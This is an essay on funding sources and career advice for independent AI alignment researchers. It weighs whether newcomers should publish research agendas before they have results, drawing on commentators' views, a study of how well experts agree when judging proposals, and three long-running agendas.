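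Funders, evaluators and people with budgets for quick grants can see an application by default, and may show it to outside experts. An author with an idea too dangerous to publish should leave it out of the application and ask evaluators to get in touch. Individuals can apply from most countries, but Habryka has found it almost impossible to send grants to Russia or India. When a reader in India suggested a research contract instead, Habryka agreed to look into it.

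The timetable is still changing. The first round closed on August 23, 2026, and Habryka planned further rounds every three months, with applications due two months before each decision. On that schedule, someone who applies in December would wait until about April for a decision. But he has said that only the first round needed a fixed closing date, and he hopes to move to monthly rounds in early 2027. A few applicants may hear much sooner from people funders have authorized to make small grants on their own.

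### Smaller funders

Some former LTFF managers still make grants part-time through the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which also put about $2 million into the first Lightcone Commons round.

On grantmaking.ai, applications are public from the start. *We're building grantmaking.ai public funding infrastructure* promises that reviews and decisions will be public too, and sets a goal of about $1 million a month if the first round goes well. Individuals have posted proposals for that round on Manifund, a site for public funding requests. Raffaello Fornasiere's, for example, is about inspecting a suspicious AI model without a safe one to compare it with. An author applying to funders like these can reuse most of the agenda as the application and add a budget.

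The Foresight Institute offers money, office space and computing power, but prefers researchers who will work in person at its hubs in San Francisco or Berlin. The deadline in its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* call was October 31, 2026, so anyone interested will have to wait for another.

Max Harms's Corrigibility Research Fund awards prizes for finished research on AI systems that accept correction from people. In *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* (2026), Harms announced $48,000 in prizes, on top of $27,000 in July, and hoped to give more than $60,000 in December. An agenda alone can't win one of these prizes, but its author could apply for one of the small grants that Harms plans to make to corrigibility projects through Lightcone Commons.

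## Whether to publish an agenda before having results

Finished work persuaded the LTFF's managers most. Newcomers usually have none, which raises the question of whether they should publish agendas at all.

Hardly anyone argues outright that independent researchers shouldn't publish an agenda before they have results. The case against it is mostly implied by career advice to beginners, such as to find a mentor, join somebody else's programme or start with something small. Critics of individual agendas, like the commenter from program induction who criticised Ruthenis's, usually object that the plan won't work and rarely that the author published it too soon.

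### The same few ideas

Some people argue that alignment funders should place many independent bets, as venture capitalists do, because a few researchers produce most of the value and nobody can identify them in advance. Wentworth (2022), in *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas*, replied that the bets would not be independent, because most newcomers start with the same few ideas.

Wentworth guessed that about 75% of newcomers from machine learning first suggest training an AI to help with alignment, for example by interpreting another AI's internals or finding flaws in its plans. People who know less about the standard arguments suggest training on human feedback, or fixing problems as they appear. Theorists tend to reinvent inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI infers what people want from how they behave. His own first idea was of this kind. He thought most newcomers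 take about five years to get from their first idea to something plausibly useful, though he had very little data.

If Wentworth is right, most first agendas describe a plan that grantmakers have seen before and that the author will eventually drop. But the most common "bad idea" on his list, automating safety work, has since become a serious area of research, including at Anthropic. In the 2025 update of *The Plan*, his own agenda, Wentworth accepts that AI will have to do some of the work if powerful AI is close. He still expects human understanding to be the main bottleneck, because somebody has to tell real progress from slop. This doesn't mean the newcomers of 2022 had good plans, but it is a reason not to abandon a whole area because an experienced researcher calls it a bad idea.

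One commenter worried that people reject ideas for not being guaranteed to work, and that since no idea is, the field will end up with many half-developed ones. Wentworth replied that critics often mean the plan will fail, because a new field always produces surprises and the plan can't survive the first one. When a critic describes one way a plan could go wrong, newcomers tend to answer that this particular failure is unlikely instead of asking what other failures it points to.

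Quintin Pope, another commenter, answered that people reason badly without experiments and that the alignment community often dismisses ideas for the wrong reasons. His example was rewarding an AI for making its user smile, which he thought was a terrible idea that would probably fail, though he had never seen a clear explanation of why it had to fail. Wentworth replied that nobody can prove such things in a preparadigmatic field, so most people should drop whatever looks unlikely to work and leave it to one or two others.

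That is a sensible way for a field to divide its effort, but an author can't easily tell how many people have already tried an idea. An agenda that names the earlier attempts and explains why they stopped would help both the author and the reader work this out.

### Topics instead of plans

Evan Hubinger, the MIRI researcher who had mentored Shimi, disputed the word "bad" in a comment on Wentworth's post. He thought that training AIs to help with alignment was a reasonable direction, but that suggestions of this kind were "entire research topics unto themselves" and not ideas for solving the problem. At a conference, somebody played the part of Wentworth and criticised the ideas of Kross, whose 2023 agenda committed to no method. That conversation and a chance meeting with Yudkowsky persuaded Kross that these ideas, too, were only research topics.

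This is the easiest objection to fix. "Train an AI to find flaws in another AI's plans" is a topic that becomes a plan once the author says which models they will use, what kinds of flaws they will plant, and how many the AI would have to miss for the author to give up. Kross needed only a couple of conversations to see the problem, so it makes sense to show a draft to two or three people before posting it.

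In *AGI safety career advice* (2023), Richard Ngo tells junior researchers to assume that conceptual work is useless until it leads to code or theorems, and that they will have to write the code or prove the theorems themselves. His main exception is threat modelling, though he finds most of that too vague as well. Few first agendas would meet this standard. It seems fair to ask instead that researchers finish one small experiment or proof and include it in the agenda.

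### Learning from mentors and small projects

Ngo thinks that alignment is short of mentors and that finding a good one should be an inexperienced researcher's main priority, even if the mentor works in another field. He accepts that people occasionally do great work without one, and advises anyone working alone in this way to choose research that gives quick feedback. Neel Nanda (2025), in *How I Think About My Research Process*, suggests that people lean on a mentor for their first project or two. A researcher can also take a problem from someone else's research agenda.

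Nanda also recommends a few weeks of throwaway projects lasting one to five days each, followed by sprints of a week or two, after which the researcher should normally move on. Learning which problems are promising takes a long time because the feedback is slow. Novices, he says, often become confident in a direction well before they can recognise a bad one. This is probably the best argument against starting with an agenda, because an agenda commits its author to a direction when their judgement is weakest.

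A software developer who moved into AI safety in 2022 spent 453 hours over most of a year on one project. The resulting paper got into a workshop at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, but the developer concluded that the team should have published what it had months earlier. The developer also spent only a few hours on each of two applications to a UK government bounty programme, and one of them won a bounty after about three weeks' work.

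Researchers can also lose time by trying to think of everything alone. In *Part 2* of an account of joining an alignment programme, the LessWrong user Loppukilpailija blamed the site's culture for suggesting that people should sit down and work out how to align a superintelligence. Loppukilpailija ended up "doing nothing", or doing work only loosely related to the problem. The researchers in the programme relied heavily on earlier work and on experiments. Wentworth's advice to start from a blank page may suit some people, but others will produce nothing that way.

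Ethan Perez, who does empirical alignment research, makes a different case for joining an existing agenda. He thinks some promising agendas have so few people working on them that one person who works quickly and well could double the good work on them. He adds that this is the wrong approach for anyone who doesn't find the existing agendas promising, and that people who dislike his research should ignore his advice on choosing projects. Someone who agrees with him could still publish a short agenda saying which part of another researcher's programme they will take on.

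The main reply is that mentors pass on their mistakes. Radford Neal, commenting on Wentworth's post, imagined a newcomer who keeps proposing ideas while a mentor explains why each one won't work. One of those explanations might be wrong, and the field might need somebody to notice. Neal thought a newcomer would find it easier to question a dismissal in a paper than one from a mentor in person. Another commenter feared that the most talented people would compete for places on training programmes and all absorb the same errors.

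Wentworth replied that he gives his trainees little feedback on their ideas because he doesn't want them to defer to him, and that he prefers them to criticise one another. He had also asked them to practise predicting his objections and Yudkowsky's. Jan Kulveit suspected that such exercises had already done harm by teaching too many people to think in a crude version of Yudkowsky's terms. Wentworth said the exercise was meant to keep his views separate from the trainees' own. One trainee had predicted his objection but still held a different view.

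TsviBT, who has worked on the hardest parts of alignment for about a decade, takes the worry about deference further in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*. TsviBT argues that the most important problems tend to be illegible, so they attract less money and fewer mentors and collaborators. A newcomer who defers to whichever mentors are available will probably end up working on something easier to explain. TsviBT admits offering no evidence for this advice, but the mechanism is plausible.

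But it supports choosing one's own problem, not announcing the choice early. TsviBT also tells researchers to invent and then break complete alignment proposals five or ten times as often as they otherwise would, and to notice when they secretly hope an idea is good because it might bring recognition or funding. An author who has just posted an agenda with a budget attached will find that hope harder to resist.

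### Wentworth on both sides

In 2021 Wentworth encouraged newcomers to form their own view of the field and publish their reasons. A year later he said most of them start with bad ideas. These positions are consistent if the author treats the agenda as something to attack and replace. Wentworth thinks people get past their first idea faster by looking for holes in their own plans and arguing with people who see the problem differently than by spending all their time on the technical details of one approach.

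In the summer of 2022 he trained about a dozen people this way at MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with mentors. Most of them changed their problem or strategy several times. He had the "very tentative and subjective" impression that the programme saved the typical participant about three years. He had no comparison group and was judging his own teaching, so the number is little more than a guess. He also suggested using how often people switch projects as a rough measure of progress, although the measure would stop working if people started switching just for the sake of it.

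On this view, a bad first agenda does little harm if its author expects to replace it, but more if a year's income depends on it. One commenter argued that flawed ideas were no reason to refuse people funding, because they would improve faster if they could work on alignment full-time. Wentworth answered that he would like funders to pay newcomers specifically to get through this stage, with training designed for it. David Manheim added that promising people who were willing to learn could already get a few months' funding for that, but that someone who only wanted to pursue one of the ideas on Wentworth's list would need "a really great argument".

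That was in 2022, and the funders have changed since. It still seems wiser for a newcomer to ask for a few months of funding to test an idea than for a year to carry it out.

### Framings without results

A machine learning researcher who looked through several alignment agendas on LessWrong thought that many were really framings, or ways of looking at a problem. In machine learning, publishing a framing without a strong result and expecting credit for it is called "flag planting". The researcher suspected that LessWrong authors overestimate how new their perspectives are, because others have had the same thoughts but not bothered to write them up.

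The person who had put the agendas forward replied that a good framing sometimes has to come first. One example was the distinction between outer alignment, which is about giving an AI the right training objective, and inner alignment, which is about whether the AI ends up pursuing it. It began without concrete examples and later helped people do concrete research. Both sides seem to be right about their own cases. An author can avoid most of the objection by claiming no credit for the agenda's framing and saying what they will do with it.

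### How well experts can judge a plan

Much of this advice assumes that an experienced researcher can recognize a good plan before anyone has carried it out. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how much such researchers agree, using 135 AI-written proposals for empirical safety research, three for each of 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety took part. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their scores in pairs, and then revised them.

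Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the pair who had discussed the same proposals separately. Before any discussion, they agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, barely above chance. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement was clearly above chance, at 68%, only when a researcher still felt strongly confident after the discussion.

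For the final benchmark, they kept only these confident judgements where the researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart, and they limited how often any one proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs. They estimated that other researchers would choose the same winner 77% of the time. For many pairs, no outside researcher had scored both proposals, so they compared a randomly drawn outside researcher's score for each. In the 50 pairs that they could compare directly, agreement was 83%.

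The 77% therefore applies to easy cases, and an author should expect something closer to 53% from ordinary readers. The ten researchers came from only two organizations and sometimes judged work outside their own area. They had about six minutes to assess each proposal and four to discuss it, which is still more than an evaluator on Lightcone Commons might have. All the proposals were for experiments, so the study is weak evidence about theoretical agendas like Ruthenis's. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the researchers could have agreed on the wrong winner.

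About a third of the disagreements had causes that an author can reduce by writing clearly and describing earlier work: in 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6% both found the text confusing, and in 9% one of them did not know about relevant earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases. Even a small early result could settle some of those, which is a better reason to run a pilot than wanting to look serious.

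AI models did worse than the researchers. The best one tested, Claude Fable 5, picked the benchmark's winner 60% of the time, and most of the others were close to chance. An author who asks a model to criticise a draft should read its objections but mostly ignore its overall verdict.

### Three agendas over time

Experts disagree about established agendas too. Two years after the LTFF's managers warmly backed Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, Ngo listed it among research that newcomers overrate.

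Wentworth has explained his agenda in a series of posts. The 2023 version of *The Plan* has two main steps. The first is to clear up basic confusions about agency and abstraction, well enough to build interpretability tools that work reliably on new systems. The second is to look through an AI's internal concepts for a good goal, then redirect the AI towards it. Earlier he had aimed at human values. He thought this was harder than getting an AI to accept correction, and that solving it would therefore solve both problems. By 2023 he had left the choice of goal open.

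He could make that change without discarding his research because he works on obstacles that many plans would run into, rather than on a single plan. According to the 2025 update of *The Plan*, most of the work in 2023 and 2024 went into "natural latents", a mathematical account of what makes a concept natural. Suppose you roll a biased die many times. Once you know the bias, seeing one roll doesn't help you predict the others, and you could still estimate the bias if any single roll were missing. A natural latent is, roughly, a summary with both properties.

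This is a real result, but it is a long way from an aligned AI. One reader of the updates complained that Wentworth didn't seem to be making much progress compared with how close he had said he was. The reader could make that comparison only because Wentworth had kept publishing his estimates.

Steven Byrnes, who criticised Ruthenis's agenda, began with much smaller ambitions. He took up alignment as a hobby in March 2019, hoping at first to write helpful comments on other people's posts. He then blogged about some original ideas, which turned out to be bad. He wrote about different ideas in his free time for about a year before applying to the LTFF. The LTFF rejected his application but told him exactly what was missing, and another funder picked it up.

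He now writes about the safety of AI that would work like the human brain. His main series on the subject, which he has since revised, introduces newcomers to the open problems, especially how to design the reward function that would shape such an AI's motives. He had a job when he published his bad ideas, so he lost little except the evenings he spent on them.

Vanessa Kosoy published her learning-theoretic agenda in 2018. She was looking for a mathematical theory of learning good enough to prove that an AI is aligned. The agenda's best-known product, infra-Bayesianism, followed in 2020. An ordinary Bayesian learner should have the true description of its environment among its hypotheses, which is impossible if the environment is bigger than the learner. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses can leave some of the world's behaviour unspecified, and the learner plans for the worst case in that part. This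 addresses part of the problem that Soares and Fallenstein had posed about a learner that belongs to the world it is learning about. Ngo named the agenda among the theoretical programmes that excited him most, although he wasn't optimistic that any of them would work out.

These three are easy to find out about because they kept going. Even the recorded failures are mostly from people who later did better. Wentworth wrote up his abandoned first idea in 2020, from notes three or four years old, and Byrnes mentioned his bad ideas after he had found a funder. Someone who posts an agenda, gets no grant and takes another job has little reason to write about it, so nobody knows how often a first agenda leads to anything.
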